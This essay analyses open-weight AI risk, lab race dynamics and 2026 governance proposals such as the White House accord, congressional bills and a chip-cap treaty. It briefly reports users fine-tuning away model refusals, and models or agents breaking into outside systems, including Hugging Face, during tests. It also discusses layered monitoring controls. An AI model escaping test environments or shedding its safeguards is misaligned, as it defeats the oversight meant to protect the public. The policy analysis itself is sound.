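A company can train a model to refuse dangerous requests before releasing it, but users can train the refusals away. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel write in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that this takes little expertise or money, and that Hugging Face hosts thousands of versions of advanced models with the safeguards deliberately removed. Users have made hundreds of such versions of gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI. In July 2025, OpenAI had delayed the model's release for more safety tests,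 in which it trained the model to carry out malicious tasks to see how dangerous it could become. The company concluded that gpt-oss was not substantially more dangerous than models people could already use, and released it.

This standard is reasonable for one release, but it permits more danger with each new model. If each model is allowed to be 10 per cent more dangerous than the last, the twentieth could be almost seven times as dangerous as the model that started the series, even though every one met the standard. Within weeks of OpenAI's release, the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability without presenting comparable tests. Özcan and colleagues want shared thresholds instead, with stricter conditions for more capable models and access to some models limited to verified users.

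### "Easy nukes" and the one willing person

Bostrom's "easy nukes" story starts from a real event. In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Lord Rutherford had called the idea of getting useful energy from the atom "moonshine". Annoyed, he went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction on the way. In Bostrom's version, Szilard also realizes that anyone could make a bomb from glass, metal and a battery.

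Szilard wants to keep this secret, but to persuade other physicists not to publish, he has to tell them why. If the government closes the physics departments, the students it sends home will wonder what was so dangerous, and some will work it out. An opponent of the ban may publish the secret to prove that the ban is useless. After the first few cities are destroyed, governments might confiscate batteries and glass, and execute people on the spot for having them. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, societies break up into factions that fight civil wars with nuclear weapons.

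A weapon can be harder to use than this and still make the world vulnerable. The more damage a single use does, the harder it can be, and if one use could kill billions, one willing group is enough. The number of people able to use the weapon therefore matters a great deal. Suppose one person in a million would use it if they could. If 10,000 people are able to, the chance that at least one of them is willing is about 1 per cent. If a million are able to, the chance is 63 per cent, and if ten million are, it is practically 100 per cent. Halving the share of willing people lowers the chance to 39 per cent for a million people, but leaves it above 99 per cent for ten million.

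Publishing a capable model could increase the number of people able to cause mass destruction, even if the model only explained the steps that amateurs currently can't manage. Bostrom notes that a dangerous technology may at first require special skills and equipment, so careful screening of laboratory staff could reduce the risk for several years. A model that gives anyone expert advice on their own laptop might shorten that period.

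### The High-tech Panopticon

Punishment would not stop people who are ready to die, so Bostrom turns to preventive policing, the capacity to stop almost every attempt before it succeeds. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million cannot be deterred, which would be over 8,000 people today.

Bostrom illustrates such policing with a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that transmit continuously. AI classifies what the wearer's hands are doing and which objects are nearby. If something looks suspicious, a "freedom officer" watches the video and can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. Software blurs intimate body parts, and both people and machines monitor the officers. He calculates that if the price fell to about $140 per person a year, the system would cost less than 1 per cent of world GDP.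 It might even save money by preventing ordinary crime.

Bostrom concedes that such a system would have serious drawbacks besides helping despots. People with unusual lives or unpopular beliefs could no longer stay anonymous, so an intolerant majority could impose its views on everyone. People who knew that everything was recorded might become guarded and bland. He also thinks that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would probably support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

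Bostrom argues for considering the system in advance because it would take years to build, while the warning might last only days or hours. For example, a laboratory might publish a paper, and a blogger might then explain how anybody could use the result for mass destruction. A government could build the system early and leave most of it switched off, but Bostrom admits that even an idle system would make oppression more likely.

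Releasing model weights affects how much of this policing a society would need. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies should make DNA to order, so that nobody can buy a synthesis machine. A company that hosts its own AI model is like those DNA suppliers because it can refuse requests, investigate suspicious customers and close accounts. Once the weights are public, the authorities have to watch for later physical steps, such as orders for materials, or monitor what people do on their own computers.

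Hosting also has a political drawback. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a blog post from August 2026, compares people who own their AI models to free yeomen and people who rent them from a few companies to serfs. Anyone who objects to the Panopticon because it gives a few officers too much power has some reason to object to an economy in which a few companies read everyone's requests.

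### Why full publication would slow the labs

In Gan's model, three labs share the risk of a catastrophe and compete for commercial leadership. Gan shows that if every lab published its capability findings at once, all three would slow to the pace a common rule would set. They would then all work from one frontier instead of three.

First, publication ends the contest between the labs. Each published discovery moves them all forward together, so none can arrive before the others. Each has a one-in-three chance of winning the prize whatever it does, so working faster no longer helps.

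Publication also makes each lab take into account all the danger it creates. Suppose three labs each do a third of the industry's research. If they keep their findings private, a lab that works hard enough to finish a month sooner gets the whole benefit of being paid a month earlier, while the danger rises only through its own third of the research. If they share their findings, the same effort adds just as much danger but brings the common frontier forward by only a third of a month, so the lab gets a third of the benefit. To be paid a full month sooner, it would have to bring all three labs forward by a month and accept the danger from all three. Someone setting a common rule for the labs would face the same choice.

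Gan calls full and immediate publication an ideal and lists three ways real releases fall short of it. A lab that publishes late has a head start until it does, which partly restores the contest. With Gan's numbers, a six-month lead multiplies a lab's odds against a given rival by about 1.6. Labs that keep some research private have a reason to speed up again. Published findings also reach foreign rivals, whom the model leaves out. If the labs shared findings only within one country, someone would have to keep them from foreigners.

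Publication would also be hard to start, because a lab that published while its rivals kept their secrets would give away its lead and get nothing in return. Full publication would therefore need a rule binding every lab, much like the speed limit it is supposed to make unnecessary.

Publishing findings is also different from releasing weights. Findings can help a rival build a better model, whereas weights let people use and modify an existing one. Astral Codex Ten points out that people who download an open model can't become a frontier lab, because progress also takes a huge amount of computing power. Gan's model includes the danger that labs lose control of their AI but not the danger that people misuse it, so the result cannot show that publication is safe in a world with easy nukes.

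Bostrom reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He warned that openness about source code and science, and possibly about capabilities, could bring competitors closer together just as advanced AI arrives. A lab might then be unable to win if it used any safety method that slowed its work or reduced performance. The two results are compatible because Bostrom's labs can still get ahead. He notes that copying an idea takes time and effort, so its inventor has a temporary monopoly even after publishing it. A little openness may leave the leader with too small a lead to slow down for safety, as in the older model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, while complete openness leaves no lead to compete for. Real labs are much more likely to end up with a small lead than with none.

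Bostrom was more confident about openness regarding safety methods and a project's goals. Outsiders could help with the safety work and monitor the organization's plans, while a rival would learn little that helped it in a race to develop AI.

### How far behind open models are

Astral Codex Ten estimates that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about six months for several years. Özcan and colleagues, writing before the latest Chinese models came out, put the performance gap at about 15 per cent and thought it might keep closing. Fortune (2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026 and said the model rivalled the top models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

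For Type-1 danger, a gap in months is more useful than a percentage because it shows how much warning people get. If the usual gap holds, anyone will be able to download a model with hacking abilities like those of OpenAI's Astra by about March 2027. In the meantime, defenders can use the closed model to find and repair the flaws attackers would look for. Six months may be long enough to repair a lot of software, but it is very little time to develop, test and manufacture a vaccine.

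### How much a model helps an amateur

The evidence that AI can help people do harm is strongest for hacking, where models have already broken into real systems, and is weaker and less direct for biology. Özcan and colleagues cite the International AI Safety Report, a UK-led assessment, which forecast that future open-weight releases would probably help even moderately skilled people with cyberattacks or biological experiments. OpenAI's test of gpt-oss compared one model with others, so it could show that a release added little to the existing danger but not how large that danger was. A more direct test would give some beginners a model and others only a search engine, then compare how far each group got with a harmless task about as difficult as a dangerous one.

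The record of past attacks is somewhat reassuring. Astral Codex Ten looked at Wikipedia's list of biological attacks by non-state groups and found a median of zero deaths. The post argues that AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. It predicts that an anthrax mailing that would have killed one person will kill two, and that the government will panic and ban open weights long before anyone can destroy a town. The post therefore advises people who fear open weights to state their prediction and save their political effort for other causes.

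This argument works only if somebody attacks during the interval, as the post acknowledges. Suppose serious attempts occur at random, once every two years on average, and AI takes a year to go from doubling an attack's effect to multiplying it by a thousand. The chance that nobody tries during that year is about 61 per cent, in which case the first attack would already be a catastrophe. But according to the post, better tools would probably make attempts more frequent, and hacking would alarm the public first.

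A ban after the first attack also could not recall the models that people had already downloaded. It would still work if those models were only slightly dangerous and the government stopped the next ones, but less well if users could make an old model much more dangerous by training it further.

### The open-weights letter and Anthropic's reply

On 24 July 2026, a week after the launch of Kimi K3, a group of companies published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), a letter urging American policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. Four days earlier, news had emerged that the Trump administration was reviving a push to ban Chinese models, according to *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). The letter had 25 signatories on the first day and 235 by 2 August (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026).

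The signatories accept that developers cannot control released weights and that modified versions are difficult to trace, but argue that attackers will have advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable ability. Many outside researchers can examine an open model and find its flaws, whereas a closed model may fail in ways that only its owner could detect. The signatories add that if everyone depends on a few closed models, each becomes a single point of failure. This is close to the worry that societies sharing one AI system are fragile.

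Commercial interest may explain some of the enthusiasm. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promoted the letter in his first post on X. Tom's Hardware points out that companies running open models in their own data centres, unlike the largest cloud providers, have not designed their own chips to replace Nvidia's. Bostrom's 2017 paper had described this incentive more generally, noting that a firm may gain by giving away an idea that makes something it owns more valuable. None of the first 25 signatories sold access to a closed frontier model, though OpenAI and Google, which do, signed later.

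Anthropic did not sign. Some people accused it of wanting a ban to protect its closed models, and Amodei answered on 27 July that he had "never advocated" one, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports. In his statement for Anthropic, he calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He also thinks that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not address the danger, because terrorists are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

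He disagrees with the letter about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he fears it would help attackers more. A capable model might help somebody quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while the defence would take years even in the best case. He offers this as a worry that rigorous tests before release should settle. He wants such tests to be compulsory for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

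Both sides could be right about different fields. A software company can send a repair to millions of computers overnight, so a model that finds flaws may help defenders more than attackers. Vaccines can't reach people that quickly. If so, a single rule for all open models would be too strict for one danger or too lax for another, which is a reason to test models for particular abilities.

### Whether destruction is getting easier

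The Type-1 argument assumes that technology may put much greater destruction within the reach of small groups. The economist Robin Hanson doubted in 2018 that this was happening. People had warned him about guns, germs, planes and hacking, but nobody had shown him data in which the harm a small group could do was rising over time. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than someone could 2,000 years ago. He also quotes Anders Sandberg, who had plotted an index of how lethal weapons are. Sandberg found that the most lethal weapons had become far more lethal, but that nuclear weapons and the AK-47 rifle were about equally lethal per dollar, and that the heavier weapons needed large support teams. He found no strong trend in the damage that small actors could do.

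Hanson's other objection is that "bad cases make bad law". An extreme and unlikely scenario can make almost any increase in government power look worthwhile, and an equally extreme scenario about tyranny can make the same increase look disastrous. He thinks analysts who look for new benefits of stronger government should look just as hard for new dangers.

The lack of a trend is good evidence against the claim that the world has been growing steadily more vulnerable. It is weaker evidence about a sudden jump, and a black ball in Bostrom's urn would be such a jump. Nielsen recalls that Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, said as an expert in explosives that the atomic bomb would never go off. Leahy could not have learned from earlier data on explosives that he was wrong.

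A reader of Hanson's post added that thieves do not pay what a weapon cost to build. Similarly, a model's cost per unit of harm might look high if training it took a large team and a lot of money, but someone who downloads and misuses it pays only for the computers to run it.

Nielsen's discussion of nuclear weapons suggests asking what makes a particular weapon hard to build, rather than whether destruction is getting easier in general. He reports that the bomb designer Ted Taylor considered one crude design so simple that he refused to describe it. The world is protected because the design needs plutonium, which is hard to make and which governments control. An AI model that explained the design to everyone would not provide the plutonium. An open model therefore adds little danger when the obstacle is a scarce material, but it could add a great deal when the materials are common and the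 obstacle is skill, as Amodei fears for viruses. A society could make the materials for viruses harder to get by requiring DNA suppliers to check what their customers order, and this would work against users of open and closed models alike.

### The people Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković objects that Bostrom says little about the few people who would destroy civilization, and writes as if their number were fixed. Ćirković suggests that totalitarianism produces many of them. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. A government that built the Panopticon to catch such people might therefore create more of them, which would seem to justify still more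 surveillance.

A novel is weak evidence for how terrorists come about, though Ćirković also cites scholars of totalitarianism on the nihilism and contempt for humanity that such regimes can produce. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of would-be destroyers would cut Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. If so, doubling it would raise the risk by only about as much, and oppression would have to multiply the number many times over to defeat the purpose of the surveillance. The deradicalization programmes that Ćirković recommends would likewise achieve little unless they were extraordinarily successful. He answers that even a dangerous technology probably takes several people working together, and that a modest reduction could buy time.

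His other proposal bears more directly on publication. Bostrom treats inventions mostly as random draws from the urn, but Ćirković wants researchers to map which technologies lead to which others, so that people can recognize a black ball and leave it in the urn. He compares this to how a mechanic can repair a car without a complete description of every part. But a good map would be dangerous to publish, because it would show anyone who wanted to cause destruction where to look. Ćirković presents both ideas as additions to Bostrom's framework, and he accepts that the Panopticon might be necessary in a sufficiently unlucky world.

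### Sharing with rivals but not with everyone

The two accounts conflict less than the advice at the start suggests. One question Zwetsloot and Dafoe ask about a technology is whether its capabilities "could easily diffuse", so a structural analyst has reason to worry about open weights too. Bostrom also worries about racing. The accounts differ in emphasis. Bostrom asks what the most dangerous person would do with a published model, while Zwetsloot and Dafoe also ask why companies publish it and how publication changes the competition.

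Whether publishing is worthwhile depends on how much it reduces the risk from the race and how much risk it adds through misuse. In Gan's main case, ideal publication cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 5.8 per cent, so publishing would be worthwhile even if it created a separate 70 per cent chance of a catastrophe through misuse. If publication instead cut the risk from 25 to 3.8 per cent, it would be worthwhile only if the added misuse risk were below about 22 per cent. If late and partial publication cut the risk only from 25 to 20 per cent, an added misuse risk of more than about 6 per cent would outweigh the benefit.

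The labs could avoid much of this trade-off, because Gan's result requires them to share findings with one another, not with the public. Three labs that exchanged every finding but released no weights would have no contest among themselves and would give amateurs nothing to download. They would still have to keep the findings from leaking. Spies in the Manhattan Project helped the Soviet Union build its bomb, though Bostrom notes that Soviet scientists would have succeeded without them within another year or two.

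No such arrangement would stop a company outside the group from releasing its own model. If ten developers can each train a dangerous model and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of publishing it, there is about a 65 per cent chance that at least one will. One cautious company that holds back hardly changes this figure, so both accounts lead to measures that apply to all developers. The tax on AI harms that Nielsen considers could cover open models, though he adds that they may also bring large benefits. A tax would discourage a careless release but could not undo one. Compulsory tests could prevent a careless release, but only if they also covered developers in China. Amodei thinks China might agree to limited cooperation against biological weapons because an engineered pandemic would threaten it as well.

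## The White House accord and stronger rules for AI developers

A test or a tax that applies to only one developer mostly helps its competitors. In the autumn of 2026, companies and politicians therefore proposed several sets of rules for all the leading developers, ranging from a voluntary American accord to an international treaty. The proposals would change different incentives, so the two accounts rank them differently.

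### What the six companies signed

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and executives from six companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Elon Musk's xAI and the chip maker Nvidia (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*), so the accord covers models that companies are already training and selling.

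The companies agreed to set up four layers of control:

- Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and in use. They cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from breaking into systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company repairs any faults.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
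- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company deals with the problems they find.

The companies will also meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord contains no penalties and no limit on how fast anyone may develop AI, and it does not require companies to publish the audit results. It leaves legislation for later: "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described it as a start that the whole industry could accept, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026).

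### The accord as a collective norm

By Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test, a collective norm needs a shared definition of the problem, agreed lines, a means of monitoring and credible punishment.

The six companies partly agree on what makes AI dangerous. They accept that a model may help someone make a weapon, and that it may attack systems without being told to. The second danger was hard to deny, because Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had recently reported that models had reached outside systems during tests. The accord does not treat the pace of development as a problem, although Amodei, Musk and Altman had publicly backed a slower pace 17 days earlier. The Hitavada reports that the leaders at the White House disagreed about the scale of the risks.

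The accord requires an auditor to assess whether a company's controls work, but it sets no common standard for how well they must work. Suppose one company aims to catch 60 per cent of attempted break-ins by its models and catches 65 per cent, while another aims for 99 per cent and catches 95. The first could pass its audit and the second could fail, even though the first misses seven times the share of attempts. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, similarly criticises the accord for leaving companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The regular meetings could eventually produce common standards.

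Monitoring is the accord's strongest point, because several groups look at the same controls. How much this helps depends on whether they rely on the same evidence. If the internal team and the outside auditor each miss 20 per cent of faults, independently, both miss only 4 per cent. But if one fault in ten leaves no trace in the company records they both use, and they each still miss 20 per cent of the rest, both miss almost 14 per cent of all faults. The board committee cannot catch the faults they miss, since it depends on what they report.

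The accord sets no penalties for companies that break it. A company could still suffer a bad reputation, but it may keep its audit results private, so customers and rivals may never hear of a failure. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, is more favourable. It calls the accord a path towards a standard of self-regulation and in many ways a positive step. Voluntary standards sometimes become stricter in practice than on paper. Once most companies in an industry hire outside auditors, a court may consider a company negligent if it does not, and an insurer may refuse to cover it.

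### Better audits and an unchanged race

Even an accord that met all four conditions might leave the race unchanged. Gan argues that the audits affect how much care a lab takes but not what it gains by being early. Each lab can still choose how much computing power to spend on making its models more capable. Writing the four layers into law would make the audits compulsory, but each lab would still decide how fast to go.

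In Gan's model, if the audits led every lab to raise the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 5 to 25 per cent, racing labs would put all the rest into capability research. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 54 per cent, whereas a common rule on speed would cut it to about 6 per cent without devoting any more computing power to safety. The labs' response is extreme, because it leaves no computing power for customers. The model ignores the income from customers, which real labs need, so they would probably speed up less and the audits would reduce the risk more.

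The accord does improve one incentive that the model leaves out. Stronger monitoring uses computing power, so a lab that adopts it alone falls behind. If six companies adopt it together, none falls behind the others. This can last only if each company knows that the others are keeping up the monitoring, and they cannot learn that from unpublished audits. A structural analyst would therefore start by making each company's audit results available to the other signatories.

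### Bostrom's four routes to stability

Bostrom asks for more, because he wants civilization to survive inventions that nobody has thought of yet. He considers four ways to stabilize a vulnerable world: restricting technological development, changing people's motives so that hardly anyone would cause devastation, building extremely effective preventive policing, and building effective global governance. He thinks permanently halting all invention would do so much harm that it would itself be a catastrophe, so he considers more limited restrictions.

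The accord restricts no technology, although a board committee could in principle persuade its company to hold back a model. The accord may change motives slightly, because an executive who has signed a public promise has more reason to be ashamed of breaking it. Regular meetings may also help rivals trust one another, and even a little more trust could matter when there are only a handful of labs.

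The internal controls are a narrow form of preventive policing. A company that watches for biological threats can stop a customer before anyone gets hurt, without the general surveillance of the High-tech Panopticon. But this works only for models that run on the company's own computers. The accord also adds nothing to global governance, since all six companies are American and no other government signed.

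The accord is therefore very weak by Bostrom's standard, as almost any realistic measure would be. His test is more useful for asking what a measure could develop into. Building a monitoring system and letting an outside auditor inspect it would make it easier for a company to comply with a future treaty, while signing a statement of principles would hardly help.

### Protective inventions before dangerous ones

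Bostrom recommends a limited restriction called differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies, especially those that could destroy civilization, and speeding up those that offer protection. The aim is to change the order in which inventions arrive, which is much easier than preventing one forever.

Suppose a model that can help amateurs make a pathogen will arrive in two years, and a way to produce vaccines very quickly will arrive in five. That would leave people exposed for three years. If the chance of a catastrophic attack is 10 per cent in each of those years, the chance of at least one attack over the three years is about 27 per cent. Delaying the model by one year and bringing the vaccines forward by one year would cut the exposure to one year and the risk to 10 per cent.

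A charity or a government can pay for faster vaccines on its own, so that part of the policy needs no agreement between rivals. Delaying dangerous models does need one, because a lab that delays alone may just let a competitor release such a model first.

Inventions are also hard to sort into protective and dangerous ones. A model that finds flaws in software helps whoever uses it first. Methods that make models follow instructions reliably are safety research, but they also make the models more valuable to customers and so increase the reward for racing. In Gan's calculations, when safety research becomes more productive, labs race faster, which cancels between 26 and 34 per cent of the gain. On this evidence, paying for protection would still help, but it would help considerably more if something also held back dangerous inventions.

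### What governments can agree in a hurry

Bostrom expects stronger rules to come too late if politicians wait until the danger is plain, because some protective systems would have to be in place before anyone invents the technology they guard against. A politician might prefer to wait because frightened governments can act quickly, but a crisis between states also destroys the trust that an agreement needs. If each government fears that the other is about to strike or launch a superintelligence, it will suspect that an offer to negotiate is meant to gain time.

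Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted to start early too. They thought it would be very unfortunate if people facing an imminent danger had to work out how to deliberate as well as what to do. Many social scientists and historians study how bad outcomes arise unintentionally, so Zwetsloot and Dafoe also wanted them to join the engineers and ethicists already working on AI policy.

Events in the autumn of 2026 partly support this pessimism. The labs and the White House reached an accord 17 days after Amodei's appeal of 12 September. But they agreed so fast because the accord contained little that the companies were unwilling to do, and because the president opposed new rules and it set none. The speed limits that several of the leaders had said they wanted would have taken longer to agree on.

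Governments can also pass far-reaching laws quickly. The United States enacted the Patriot Act, which greatly expanded government surveillance, 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. That law gave new powers to existing police forces and intelligence agencies, but a new inspectorate for AI labs would first have to hire people who understand the models, and a treaty would also need the consent of rivals. The Patriot Act is also a warning that a frightened legislature may accept powers it would have limited after a longer debate.

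### Three proposals in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, none of which had become law. The news site Transformer compares them in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each proposal would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models, let the government block dangerous ones, and leave stronger state laws in force.

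The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards. It would create a means of punishing developers, which the accord lacks, without specifying in advance what they must do to avoid punishment. Developers might be more careful because they could not predict which models the regulator would block. But they might also conclude that a regulator without fixed standards would rarely dare to block a very large company's product.

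Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get the government's approval before releasing an advanced model. This sets a clear threshold that everyone can see. It would weaken the incentive to skimp on tests, because a company would gain nothing by finishing first if it then failed to get approval. But the approval rule would not prevent harm from models that a lab has yet to release. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were still being tested, and a lab could use an unreleased model to build the next one.

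The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would go further. Government evaluators would work inside the companies, where they could see unreleased models. Developers would be liable if a model's unintended actions harmed outsiders, so they would bear more of the risk externality. The government could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow, which is the only one of these measures that would reduce the reward for speed itself.

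The effect of a speed limit would depend on how much delay the government was willing to impose. If it allowed at most a year, even the best common limit in Gan's model would lower the chance of catastrophe only from 75 to 47 per cent. A rule could also limit risk directly. In the AI Futures Project scenario on which Gan bases these numbers, independent assessors estimate the risk each company is running, the government caps it, and the chance of catastrophe falls to about 40 per cent. That figure is the forecasters' judgement, and it assumes that assessors can measure the risk, which is harder than counting chips or checking a release date.

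Most measures in the SAFE AI Act would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028, long after the 6 to 12 months covered by Amodei's September 2026 warning. The delay would give the regulator time to hire staff and write sensible rules. Congress could shorten the dangerous part of the delay by sending in evaluators before imposing limits, since evaluators can start learning about a company before the final standards exist.

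A structural analyst would prefer the SAFE AI Act to the other two because it deals with both the externality and the contest. Bostrom would see it as partial protection, since Congress cannot bind a laboratory in another country. But he would have reason to value evaluators already inside the labs when something went wrong, because without them the government would have to improvise.

### The Paris Call and the Manchester Compact

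Governments outside the United States have mostly proposed declarations. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines and no common limits on risk.

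The alerts are the more useful promise, because each lab otherwise sees only its own near misses and may learn too late that another lab has already had the same failure. But a company that reports an incident may lose customers to one that keeps quiet. A legal duty to report would remove that disadvantage. The Call's reach was also limited, since Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign it.

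Britain hopes to bring in more countries. In a speech on 30 November that his office published as *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 includes both the United States and China, which is a considerable advantage over a declaration that neither has joined.

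Its members' declarations are not legally binding, though, and almost any government can endorse human control while the term remains undefined. Governments could disagree, for example, about whether an official's hurried approval of automated decisions counts as human oversight. By Zwetsloot and Dafoe's conditions, the proposal begins to define a problem but leaves limits, monitoring and penalties for later. It may also delay stricter rules in Britain. Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* that Burnham wanted international principles to come before a dedicated British AI bill, which a parliamentary committee had called for in September.

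In *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, responded to speeches at the United Nations in September 2026. It welcomed world leaders' calls for pacing and coordination but asked for practical solutions.

### A treaty to postpone superintelligence

The most demanding proposal is an international agreement to postpone artificial superintelligence, possibly for decades, until people know how to make it safe. The idea has some public support. Hiscott and Hendrycks report the launch of Team Human, a movement that demands an international agreement to slow AI down.

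Such a treaty would probably regulate chips, because large numbers of advanced chips are harder to copy and hide than software. Governments would register the chips, gather most of them in declared data centres and let foreign inspectors check how the owners used them. They would also cap the computation used in any one training run.

Inspectors could ignore small groups of chips, at least at first, because these would take years to reach the cap. If the cap is 10²⁴ operations and one chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a single chip would take about 79 years to reach it, 16 chips about five years, and 10,000 chips about three days. Inspectors would therefore concentrate on large data centres, which need a great deal of electricity and are hard to conceal.

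Better training methods would gradually undermine the cap. If researchers cut the computation needed to train an equally capable model by two-thirds each year, after five years it would take 1/243 as much, and 16 chips could train the model in about a week. The treaty would then have to lower the cap repeatedly or restrict research into more efficient training. Lowering the cap would bring more and more ordinary computers under inspection. Restricting research would mean monitoring what scientists discuss and publish, which is much more intrusive than counting chips. So a treaty of this kind can gain time with fairly little intrusion at first, but it becomes more intrusive the longer it lasts.

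This treaty uses two of Bostrom's routes, restricting technology and global governance. It would also remove the competition that structural analysts worry about, provided that every country able to train such models joined. If one stayed out, it would gain a lead over the members.

| Proposal | Incentive it changes | Gap it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Six companies share the cost of controls, so each loses less by adopting them | No penalties, common standards or limit on speed |
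| FRONTIER Act | A dangerous model may earn nothing if the regulator blocks it | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | A company cannot sell an advanced model before approval | Dangers during development and internal use |
| SAFE AI Act | Developers pay for harm to outsiders, and may gain less from speed | Most measures start after 18 months, and foreign labs remain free |
| Paris Call | Labs can learn from one another's incidents | Honest reporting may cost customers, and major countries and companies are missing |
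| Manchester Compact | Perhaps a government's fear of looking careless | No agreed meaning of human control, and no penalties yet |
| Treaty to postpone superintelligence | No member gains a lead by training a stronger model | Countries outside it, and methods that need fewer chips |

### Concentrated power and single mistakes

Every enforceable proposal gives somebody the power to stop a company, and critics fear that officials would misuse that power. A government could approve friendly companies' models and delay its opponents'. It might also use its access to take the best models for itself. In September 2026 a coalition of advocates was already objecting to a confidential process that would give the federal government priority access to frontier AI. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asks Trump to publish the voluntary framework behind an executive order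 of 2 June.

Governments can limit such powers when they create them. A regulator that can block a model under published rules, and must defend its decision in court, has less room for abuse than one that can take over a company or direct its research. The risk of abuse is greater with the general capacity that Bostrom considers, because an authority that must be ready for any invention cannot limit itself to a short list of known dangers. This is a good reason to try narrow rules first where they might be enough.

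A single regulator's mistakes also affect everyone. If it approves 5 per cent of dangerous models, the public may trust those models more than if nobody had tested them. If two regulators with that same error rate had to approve each model, and their errors were independent, they would approve only 0.25 per cent of dangerous models. But if each also blocked 10 per cent of safe models, together they would block 19 per cent. Whether the extra safety justifies blocking more safe models depends on how much harm one dangerous model could do, so a second check makes more sense for models that could help cause a pandemic than for those that could at worst write a bad contract.

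### Rules that favour established companies

A licence can also protect the companies that already have one. If complying with a rule costs $50 million a year, that is 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion and half for one that earns $100 million. Even a sensible rule can therefore keep new companies out.

Secrecy makes this worse. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that critics fear the government may be quietly deciding who gets a head start. Large companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft had reviewed the government's evaluation framework with the White House, while smaller labs could not prepare for rules they had not seen. Gan cites a law firm's warning that the accord's regular meetings may also raise antitrust concerns, because rivals who meet to set safety standards could agree on standards that nobody else can afford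 to meet.

Legislators can address much of this objection through the design of the rules. They can apply the rules only to models above a certain level of capability, so that a small company with an ordinary model pays nothing, and they can pay for the evaluations from public funds. They can publish the standards but keep individual test questions secret, so that developers cannot train a model merely to pass. A small company that trains an exceptionally dangerous model should still face the full rules, because its size does not make the model safer.

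In most of the mathematical models, having fewer competitors makes the race slower and safer, so a rule that keeps newcomers out might reduce the danger while raising prices and concentrating power. A structural analyst has to count both effects, since Zwetsloot and Dafoe included monopoly in their original list of harms.

### Treaties without a world government

No authority above states can make the United States, China or any other country accept limits on AI. In July 2026 delegates met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, but Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) found the two countries moving further apart. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue, however, that even rivals have sometimes agreed to limit a new technology's side effects once their leaders realized they shared the danger. Their two examples, the Montreal Protocol and the Anti-Ballistic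 Missile Treaty, show how states reached such agreements and where the agreements fell short.

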